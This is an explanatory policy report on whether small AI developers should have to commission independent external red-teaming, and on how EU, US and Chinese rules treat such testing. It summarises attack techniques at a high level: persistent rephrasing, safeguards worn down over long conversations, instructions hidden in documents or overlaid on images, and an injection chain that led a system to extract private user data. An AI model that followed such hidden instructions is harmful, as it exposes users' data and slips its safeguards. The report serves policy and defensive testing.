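# Requiring independent external red-teaming from small AI developers

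## What an external red-team test involves

Red-teaming means attacking an AI model or system to find harmful abilities, failures or ways around its safeguards. The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s had "red teams" playing the Soviet Union against "blue teams" playing the United States. The computer security field later adopted the idea, and AI companies followed. Some AI rules now call for developers to have outsiders test their models, and legislators have proposed more such rules. A small developer, meaning a company that builds or substantially modifies AI models with few staff and little revenue, may lack both the money to hire testers and the people to work with them. Proposals for such companies fall into four groups: exempt them, have them hire accredited private testers, have government do the testing, or let several developers share testers. How well any of these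 would work depends partly on what a test requires of the company.

### Red-teaming, evaluation and audit

A model evaluation is any structured test of what a model can or tends to do. Red-teaming is one kind, and another is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that makes it easy to compare models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the work of Microsoft's in-house red team and distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking. Benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined, while red-teaming can find new ones but takes much more human effort.

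Unlike red-teaming, a compliance audit checks that a company follows its stated safety rules. The auditor might do this without prompting the model, for example by confirming that the company ran the tests it promised before release. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) cites a warning from the older security literature that people who treat a red-team exercise as an audit may share less about possible weaknesses.

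Organizations define red-teaming differently. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines it as third-party evaluation, which would exclude Microsoft's own team. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reserves the term for stress-testing particular safeguards. It has separate categories for evaluations that outside laboratories run with their own methods and for reviews in which outsiders examine OpenAI's tests instead of running new ones. If a rule required only "external testing", a developer could offer any of these.

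A tester can be external without being independent. An external tester is any person or body outside the developer, while independence requires freedom to choose methods, reach conclusions and report them without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the resources. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites research on early audits that were called "external" although the developer had picked and paid the assessor, set the scope, and in some cases could veto publication of bad results.

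### One engagement from start to finish

A hypothetical company of fifteen people, none of them a safety specialist, has adapted an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to summarise patients' records. The steps it would go through in an external red-team test follow Microsoft's account and *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024).

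A red-team test starts with choosing a threat, which means specifying who might use the system to do what harm, and to whom. At OpenAI, internal staff generally make the first choice, because they have seen the early evaluation results and know what the new model is likely to do better. Microsoft's team starts with the damage an attack could do and works backwards to the routes an attacker could take. This saves effort, because a small model that cannot read base64, a way of encoding data as text, does not need testing against instructions hidden in base64, and one with only basic knowledge of biology may not need a biological-weapons test. The records company may therefore have a short list of threats, but somebody still has to write it and decide how much risk is acceptable. An engineer who has never done this may well copy a large laboratory's list or leave the choice to the tester.

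Then the company has to find testers. OpenAI draws on individual experts, academic groups and specialist firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the supply of specialists as a small number of private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government agencies. Besides paying for the test, the company has to tell good testers from bad. The buyer's guide covered in Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* suggests asking how a vendor calculates severity, whether it can reproduce its results and how long it keeps sensitive prompts. A company of fifteen people with no specialist can ask these questions but will have trouble judging the answers.

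The developer must also draft confidentiality terms and later review what the testers want to publish. OpenAI's testers, for example, sign non-disclosure agreements, keep the outputs of unreleased models confidential, and submit publications for the company's approval. The records company must also prepare realistic files that contain no real patients. If it had built on a closed model hosted by another company, it might have needed that company's consent too. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models, got no reply, and did not attack them.

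The developer then gives the testers a version of the system to attack. Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four versions, from an early snapshot without safeguards to the released product with all its monitoring. A snapshot without safeguards helps testers explore what the underlying model can do, but it does not represent the product users will get, and preparing one can take separate engineering work. Staff also set up accounts and an interface, describe the system and its existing safeguards, and write instructions on what to test and how to record it. At the records company, the few engineers trying to ship the product have to do all this, and they have to keep one version of it unchanged while the testers work.

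The attack stage probably requires the least work from the developer, whose staff mainly keep the test system running and answer questions. Testers rephrase requests that the model has refused, gradually weaken its safeguards over a long conversation, or hide instructions in material the system will read. A records summariser is exposed to hidden instructions because a document from outside can contain text that the model treats as a command. Many attacks are simple. Microsoft's team found a vision model that usually refused harmful typed requests but often complied when the instructions appeared as text laid over an image. In a more elaborate operation, the team used prompts in a less common language to discover a system's internal functions, planted instructions that made the system write a script calling them, and ran the script to extract private user data.

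To turn alarming transcripts into a list of flaws, staff have to decide which outputs break the company's policies and, where no policy covers the case, whether to write one. They also need to know how often a failure recurs, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The team has turned to subject experts for content in fields such as medicine. The records company may have no written policy to judge outputs against, and perhaps no clinician to say whether an odd summary is dangerous or merely clumsy.

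Testers usually don't fix the flaws they find. Microsoft's red team only identifies risks, and product teams have their own resources to fix them. Some fixes are routine. One video application had a flaw in an outdated component, which the service updated and isolated. A model whose safeguards fail under persistent questioning may need retraining or extra filters, and at the records company the same engineers would have to do that work.

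A typical red team would make up a large part of the records company. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. Of the 13 who gave a team size, 11 were in red teams of 4 to 15 people. Three of the 17 were engineers who also worked as red-teamers. This arrangement takes up engineers' time, and the people who built a system also have reasons to want it to withstand the attacks. One interviewee recalled leaders who ordered the attacks to stop because they wanted the defending side to win.

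Systems need retesting after repairs because fixes can introduce new faults. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. OpenAI reduces the work of retesting by turning testers' prompts into automated evaluations. For its image generator DALL-E 3, staff used GPT-4 to generate more prompts from the red team's, then ran a classifier to check that the system refused or rewrote the offending requests. A small company could do this on a smaller scale if an engineer had time to build and maintain the evaluations. Otherwise, it would have to bring the testers back for each retest.

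The last step is the report. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks for enough detail to let readers judge the quality and limits of a test and, where feasible, repeat it. The UK AI Security Institute, summarising that advice, adds that evaluators should hold back sensitive material such as jailbreak methods. The developer's staff have to check the draft for errors and secrets, decide who gets which version, and warn anyone else affected by any flaw the test found. Nobody has settled how to give that warning. At the workshop behind Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said it is unclear whom to tell when a flaw in one company's model also affects everyone who builds on it. The records company, which builds on someone else's model, might be the last to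 hear of such a flaw.

### What a result is worth

A successful attack is good evidence of a flaw, because the transcript records the failure. It doesn't show how often users would encounter the failure or how much harm would follow. A test that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, says that the outcome of adversarial testing depends heavily on the testers' skill and creativity, and that even expert teams might miss new methods of attack.

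Testers with more time are much more likely to find rare failures. Suppose one attempt in a thousand would trigger a certain failure. A tester who makes 500 independent attempts has about a 61 percent chance (0.999^500) of missing it. With 5,000 attempts, the chance falls below 1 percent. Real attempts are not independent. A skilled tester learns from each one and is less likely to miss the failure than these figures imply, while a tester who keeps repeating one trick is more likely to miss it.

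*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites studies in which testers who saw only a model's inputs and outputs detected too few of the risks. It also notes that tests may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than users will later give it.

Short deadlines also change where testers look. In one exercise that Feffer and colleagues examined in 2024, some testers who were short of time kept returning to the same risk area because they could easily get harmful outputs there. Testers also look mostly for the harms named in their instructions, so a clean result is not evidence that other harms are absent. Microsoft's team aims to make attacks cost more than they are worth, rather than to prove that a system is safe. It cites theoretical work showing that a long enough prompt can draw out any output to which a language model gives some probability. A clean report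 therefore means little to a regulator who doesn't also know the testers' skills, hours, access and instructions.

### Whether methods have become more standard

Early exercises rarely supplied those details in a standard form. Feffer and colleagues (2024) reviewed six of them, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude, and a mix of models at the DEF CON hacker convention, along with 104 research papers. Some exercises focused on specific risks, such as those to national security, while others covered anything "harmful". The testers were selected experts, crowdworkers or other language models. Crowdworkers spent 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two company efforts ran for six or seven months. Only half of the exercises resulted in published examples of bad behaviour, and none resulted in a full account of costs.

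All six exercises found problems, and none ended in a decision to withhold the model. The problems may have been fixable, but so little was published about the fixes that outsiders often couldn't tell. The study concluded that red-teaming had exposed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss, but that presenting it as the answer to every risk verged on "security theater".

Microsoft's record shows that a single organisation can settle on a consistent method for red-teaming. By October 2024 its red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, describing each by the system, the person the testers imitate, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. But the team was testing its colleagues' products, and both sides had permanent staff, so this is weak evidence of how a small company would fare with outside testers under contract. The team also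 lists standardisation as an open question.

Work from 2025 and 2026 shows some progress, but little of it in practice. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria, and the Frontier Model Forum reported that the lack of technical standards made assessors' results hard to compare. In November 2026 Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, definitions of harm and time allowed, so two tests of the same system for the same harm could have almost nothing in common.

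There is not yet a generally recognised red-team test that a small developer could commission and pass, but formal standards are in preparation. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, begun in April 2025, is meant to give guidance on planning and carrying out red-team assessments. Its companion, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, covers text-generating systems and has reached a working-group draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), issued by government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, gives advice for outside evaluators. Guidance on how to plan and write up a test seems to be arriving sooner than agreement on how much testing is enough.

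### How far automated attacks replace people

Automation could help a company short of staff. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes manual testing as slow and dependent on skilled professionals, and favours a hybrid in which people direct large-scale automated testing. Large developers already work this way. Microsoft's free tool PyRIT generates variations on a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the answers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google uses Gemini models to attack other Gemini models at scale, alongside human testers, and that this automation has shortened the time between finding a problem and fixing it.

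In late 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, which included a human contest with $20,000 in prizes, reported that people still consistently outperformed automated methods, especially where defences change or depend on context. Ren and colleagues asked 15 red-teamers about automated tools, and 11 had high hopes for them but did not rely on the ones available.

Attacking models have improved since that evidence was gathered. The 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues gives a better idea of what a small company could now do for itself. An attacking model small enough to run on a single 48-gigabyte graphics card wrote prompts, then refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. When the researchers used a frontier model as the attacker instead, all success rates rose.

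The experiment also shows how much the results still depend on the person who writes the instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they did not, although only particular templates included examples, and other features of those templates may explain part of the gap. Against GLM-5.2, one of the more heavily guarded targets, a broad request to look for physical harm succeeded 13.9 percent of the time. Naming the poison ricin cut that to 5.3 percent, because the explicit request triggered refusals. If someone at the records company asked only for the worst outcome by name, the test could be weak and its low success rate falsely reassuring.

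People also need to do some of the scoring. Microsoft's team found that language models judge simple matters such as hate speech well enough, but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons-related science. A company that summarises patients' records could use automation to run the attacks cheaply, but would still need a clinician to read the answers.

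## What current rules ask of small developers

The main AI laws in the European Union and the United States do not require a typical small developer to have outsiders red-team its model. Most apply only above a threshold of annual revenue or training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A small company could still cross the EU's compute threshold, and a few other rules apply to small companies because of what their products do.

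### The EU's duty to test

The EU AI Act's strictest testing duty applies to companies that put systemic-risk models on the market, which the Act calls providers. Systemic-risk models are general-purpose models that EU law treats as capable enough to cause large-scale harm. *Article 55* requires their providers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The duty took effect in August 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce it in August 2026. The article doesn't say who must do the testing, so a provider could use its own staff.

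Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, regardless of the company's size. The European Commission can change this threshold. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi also reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. If the threshold stays the same while computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will start to cross it.

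The fifteen-person company that adapted an open-weight model to summarise patients' records would almost certainly not have this duty, even if the original model carries systemic risk. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original, and fine-tuning on medical text takes far less.

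### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The requirement to use outside testers comes from a voluntary code. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission explains that independent experts prepared the Code to help companies comply with the AI Act. Providers who sign can show compliance by following the Code, and those who don't sign must show it in some other way. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including small ones such as Pleias, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. That chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, so a signatory without such a model doesn't have to hire outside testers.

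Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires the developer to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" evaluate the model before release, in addition to evaluating it itself. The Code lists red-teaming as one of several possible methods. But evaluations must also show how well the model's safeguards hold up under attack, for example against jailbreaks or retraining that strips them out, so some red-teaming is hard to avoid.

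Every signatory with a systemic-risk model must consider at least four risks: loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators need significant expertise in the risk they test. A specialist in biological weapons may know little about hacking, so one developer could need several firms.

The Code requires the developer to supply enough time, computing power and engineering help for evaluations. It gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most of them. Where appropriate, the developer must also provide access to the model's internal calculations and to the version with the fewest safeguards. An independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and must reach its conclusions free from the developer's control.

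After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including its least restricted version, and publish criteria for choosing among applicants. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and in most cases it can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. For a company with a few engineers, running an application scheme and supporting outside researchers may be as hard as the test before release.

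### Two exceptions and an offer of help

A developer can skip external evaluation of a particular risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The developer must run lightweight benchmarks relevant to the risk, and the new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the harm could occur, and know of no difference in design, abilities or safeguards that would make the harm much more likely.

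This exception suits companies that already have a model. The Code assumes that a developer knows its own earlier models well enough to use them as references. A developer can use another company's model only if it has all the information that a full risk assessment would require, including the parameters. A start-up releasing its first model therefore can't usually compare it with a closed model from a large laboratory. An open-weight model is a better candidate, but its parameters alone may not be enough, because companies often keep their training data and safety tests private. If the reference model later no longer counts as safe, the start-up has six months to find another one or do everything it had skipped.

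Under the other exception, a developer may go ahead without external evaluation if it starts looking for evaluators early, promptly notifies those it identifies and still fails to appoint a qualified one. The Code's example of a reasonable search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable, which could mean adding safeguards or delaying the release.

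The Code doesn't specify whether a search has failed if qualified evaluators exist but cost too much. A small developer could read the Code's phrase "fail to appoint" as covering price, but the AI Office could just as well read it more narrowly. The exception doesn't save much time either. A 20-day call followed by a 20-day evaluation takes eight working weeks, not counting contracts and repairs, although a developer can run the call while still training the model.

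Signatories that are small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) or small mid-cap companies (SMCs) can also ask the AI Office for help. SMEs have fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million, according to the European Parliament (2026). SMCs exceed those limits but have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million, according to the Commission's definition, as given by the Council of the EU.

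*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July, added both definitions to the AI Act. The limits for SMCs may come to differ between EU laws. European Family Businesses' *Small Mid-Caps (SMCs)* reports that a provisional deal in June 2026 on a different package of laws would raise the limits to 1,000 employees and €200 million in turnover. Those higher limits would not automatically apply to the AI Act, because it refers to a 2025 Commission recommendation.

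The offer of help is vague. SMEs and SMCs "may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources", but the Code does not guarantee money or a list of evaluators. It is unclear whether the Office has given any company such support. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, an account of a July 2026 meeting between signatories and the Office, mentions monitoring after release and copyright but no help with finding evaluators. According to Bristows' *EU AI Act general purpose AI code of practice*, the Office promised that for the first year from August 2025 it would treat signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. This leniency applied to signatories of any size.

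The Code's only firm concession to company size is that SMEs and SMCs may put less detail in the report they send the AI Office about each model. The July 2026 amendments didn't change Article 55.

### EU rules that depend on the product

Small companies are more likely to fall under the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, though many of those rules do not yet apply. The rules depend on how a system is used, so they can apply to a company that has not trained a large model. Some high-risk systems need approval from a notified body, an assessor designated by a national authority to check products against EU rules. The patient-records summariser might need this approval if it counts as a medical device. The assessment covers technical documents and quality controls and can include tests, but it is closer to an audit than to a red-team exercise.

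The 2026 amendments made this assessment somewhat easier for smaller companies. ACT, a trade group that lobbied for the changes, welcomes the extension of several SME concessions to SMCs in *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). Both groups can now use a simplified documentation form, which notified bodies must accept, and can scale their quality management to their size. The AI Office may also set up an EU-level sandbox, a supervised environment for testing systems before they go on sale, in which both groups would get priority. Member states have until August 2027 to open their own sandboxes.

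The amendments make the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment of certain high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Office delegates the work to a notified body, which the developer pays directly. EU law thus already has a version of government-supervised private testing, though its purpose is to check compliance. The amendments could also help the records company. When a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply information and technical access, including for testing, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

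One new prohibition gives even tiny companies a reason to red-team. The amendments ban AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Small companies are not exempt. The ban covers a general image generator if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it, taking foreseeable misuse into account. A three-person start-up selling an image generator would struggle to know whether its filters were adequate without attacking them, although the law doesn't require it to hire outsiders. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, red-teaming to check compliance with the ban on child abuse material is legitimate where national law provides a defence.

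### State laws in the United States

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, which build the most advanced models. Each covered company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The audit requirement begins on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which was written before the signing. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency will enforce the law, which gives private citizens no right to sue.

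The audit requirement applies only to frontier model developers whose gross revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, so small developers don't have to pay for an audit. But according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, frontier developers of any size must report critical safety incidents, so a start-up that trained a frontier model would have to report them too.

Illinois law requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, third-party evaluations. An auditor checks whether they comply but doesn't have to attack the model. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a shift from relying on developers' own reports to independent verification. But a company that did what its framework promised could pass the audit even if a good red team could quickly break its model.

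California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of frontier models to publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents. Neither law requires an annual third-party audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. SB 53 covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places heavier duties on those with revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in risk assessments, but a company that used none could report that. A smaller company above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about a new model and report critical incidents.

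In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further California laws that set rules for testers but don't require developers to use them. SB 813 takes effect on January 1, 2027. The office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, describes it as a voluntary scheme in which a state agency oversees "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems and models. Its companion, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive.

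SB 813 requires nothing of a small developer, although one might pay for an assessment to reassure a hospital or another cautious customer. That assessment may or may not include red-teaming. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of the bill defined a "covered audit" as either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The second kind could include an attack on the model if the standard called for one. OpenAI and Anthropic backed both California laws and the Illinois law, according to MLex (2026).

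### Federal commitments and bills

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary arrangements with large companies. An executive order in June 2026 promised a voluntary framework for assessing models, but the administration kept the details private. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories have complained and that critics warn the government may be deciding who gets a head start. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reviewed the framework with the White House in August. A small developer that hasn't seen the tests can't prepare for them or judge what taking part would cost.

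The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also concerns big companies. Small developers that have not joined it have no obligations under it. Members of Congress have proposed bills to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law by early December 2026.

### China's assessment before launch

China's rules apply more directly to small developers. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) require a security assessment for public services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The Measures set no minimum for revenue, staff or training compute, so even a start-up's public chatbot may need an assessment. They do not apply to companies that use a model only internally.

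The developer doesn't have to hire outsiders for this assessment. TC260-003, a 2024 technical document on how to do it, let a company do the work in-house or commission a third party. It called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and for human reviewers to check the answers to at least 1,000 of them and find at least 90 percent acceptable. This is model evaluation, and much of it tests for content that Chinese law prohibits. A small team can use a fixed question bank more easily than it can mount an open-ended attack, but a pass is weak evidence that the model's safeguards would withstand a persistent attacker.

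### The rules side by side

| Rule | Binding? | Attack on the model? | Role of outsiders | Small developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes | Required | None required | Only with a systemic-risk model |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Voluntary | Required as part of wider evaluation | Evaluate the model, with two exceptions | Only signatories with a systemic-risk model |
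| EU rules on high-risk systems | Yes, not yet fully in application | Not specifically | Assess compliance for some systems | Yes, with lighter paperwork |
| EU ban on AI-made intimate images | Yes | Not specifically, but useful for checking safeguards | None required | Yes |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, audits from 2028 | Not required | Audit compliance every year | No audit; incident reports if they build frontier models |
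| California SB 53 | Yes | Not specifically | None required | Basic disclosures and incident reports if they build frontier models |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | Not specifically | No annual audit | Aimed at large developers |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Voluntary for developers | Depends on the standard used | Assess systems at the developer's request | Optional |
| China's security assessment | Yes | Test questions, not open-ended attacks | Optional | Yes, if they offer a covered public service |

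## The case for exempting small developers

Current rules already spare most small developers from outside testing, so supporters of an exemption are mainly defending existing thresholds and opposing new rules that might cover more developers. They made their case in disputes over drafts of the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, the Illinois audit bill in May 2026, and a proposed federal safety bill in October and November 2026.

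### What supporters of an exemption argue

Supporters of an exemption most often object to the cost of testing. Jeremy Kudon directs the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies. While the Illinois bill was in committee, Shaw Local reported, Kudon called the audits an "expensive requirement" for startups with few or no lawyers, which would have to spend scarce capital on lawyers and lobbyists. Much of this cost is fixed, because a company of any size has to read the law, negotiate a contract and prepare a version of the model for testing. If that takes two engineers a month, a company with ten engineers loses a fifth of its engineering time for that month, while one with a thousand loses 0.2%.

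David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, made the same argument on November 30, 2026, against a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks said that organisations with more resources could absorb the costs more easily, which would favour them over smaller rivals.

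The argument about fixed costs is sound, but it did not fit the Illinois bill well, because the bill's revenue threshold meant that a startup without a lawyer would not have had to buy an audit. OpenAI testified for the bill partly because it believed that rules aimed at the most capable models leave smaller companies free to grow.

Supporters also object that testers have no agreed standard to test against. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology trade group, told the Illinois committee that the bill would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. A week earlier the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had said nothing in the bill would stop a next-door neighbour from serving as an auditor. Legislators then amended the bill to specify who could carry out an audit and what an audit had to cover, but Linero maintained the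 objection.

The wide variation in red-teaming instructions supports Linero's objection. A small developer can't know in advance how much testing will be enough, and it has no specialist to dispute a tester's judgement. But large developers lack a standard too, so the objection is more a reason to write one, or to delay the requirement for everybody, than to exempt small developers.

In the EU, the trade group ACT complained that under the third draft of the Code of Practice, smaller companies were "effectively held to the same standards as major developers" despite the draft's general promises of flexibility. The draft called for evaluations as rigorous as work in leading scientific journals or at major machine-learning conferences. A small company without the money or expertise could do less only if it notified the AI Office and negotiated an alternative. The draft gave no example of an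 acceptable alternative, and ACT expected case-by-case bargaining to be slow and unpredictable.

ACT wanted duties scaled to a company's size rather than a complete exemption. It also wanted templates, checklists and deadlines for the AI Office. The final Code's statement that the Office "may provide support or resources" is no more definite than the flexibility ACT had criticised.

The last complaint is that the thresholds will eventually cover small companies. Kudon said that as AI grows, "$500 million in revenue is actually not that much money". Kudon also argued that small companies adapting open-source models could count as frontier developers because of the compute used to train the original. Sacks said in October that a federal bill drafted by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech,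 Sacks Warns* (2026).

A fixed compute threshold will start to cover small developers much sooner than a fixed revenue threshold. With inflation at 3 percent a year, $500 million a decade from now will buy what about $372 million buys today, which is still more revenue than a small company has. The price of compute falls much faster than money loses value. If it halves every two and a half years, training a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations will cost a quarter as much in five years. Legislators can correct for this by raising the threshold, but they have to remember to do it.

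### Whether small developers pose less risk

These complaints would matter less if small developers could do as much harm as large ones. When a hazard is serious, legislators often impose a safety rule even though they accept that it costs small firms proportionally more. The case for exemption therefore depends heavily on the claim that small developers pose less risk.

One reason to believe the claim is that small companies can't afford much compute, and models trained with little compute can't do much. The first half is largely true. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second in theory, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 8,000 of these chips a full year, which is far more than a company of fifteen people could afford.

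The second half has become much weaker. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records, and that Kaplan attributed the efficiency to rapid progress in algorithms. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) adds that the figure includes the training that follows pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

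A startup that matched one of these Claude models with the same amount of compute would have no duties under California's SB 53, because it would fall below the law's threshold. Sacks compared the proposed threshold of 10^25 operations with about 10^27 for leading models, a hundredfold gap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less than ten times the proposed threshold, so it was closer to the frontier than Sacks suggested.

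Compute may still distinguish the very strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. However, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch's researchers attributed this partly to a chip shortage and expected GPT-6 to resume the upward trend.

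Training after the first stage can also make a model much more capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, where a model learns to solve problems and write code. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, which had the better pretraining result. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small gaps may mean little.

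This matters for small companies because they usually start from someone else's model. The EU's one-third-of-compute rule for modified models is based on the assumption that modifications using little compute change a model only slightly. Reinforcement learning could make that assumption false, although Kaplan's figures don't show how much compute each of these gains took.

Small companies can start from very capable models, partly because of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes an estimate by IFP, a US think tank. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, which by past trends should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, though it had little direct evidence to calibrate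 the estimate.

American companies are trying to stop distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences, such as hiding the model's full reasoning, have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. ChinaTalk notes that customers who use Claude for programming still see the code it writes and the tools it calls, which is enough to train on. The laboratories accused of distillation are much larger than a typical small developer, but several of them release their models' weights, so a small developer can benefit from distillation without doing it.

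Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open-weight models lag behind proprietary ones by finding the first public proprietary model to reach each open-weight model's score on a general capability index. Several leading open-weight models were two to six months behind when released. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched on December 3, 2026 a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The true lag may be longer, because laboratories may reach a score privately before releasing a model.

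The lag is also longer for some dangerous abilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the leading open-weight model for cyber tasks, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that limits on chips and distillation could widen the general gap to nine months. Even then, small developers would wait less than a year for a model as capable as today's best.

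The delay matters because frontier models already have some dangerous abilities. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports regulation, told Illinois legislators in May 2026 that three leading companies had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. Open-weight models may since have caught up with those models in general ability, though perhaps not in biology, because a general index doesn't measure it and a developer can remove dangerous material from the training data.

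Supporters of an exemption can reasonably reply that a small company that adapts an open-weight model didn't create the model's dangerous ability, and that an attacker can download the original model without using the company's product. If a company that adapted such a model to summarise patients' records had to test whether it would help with weapons, it would mostly repeat work that the original developer should have done.

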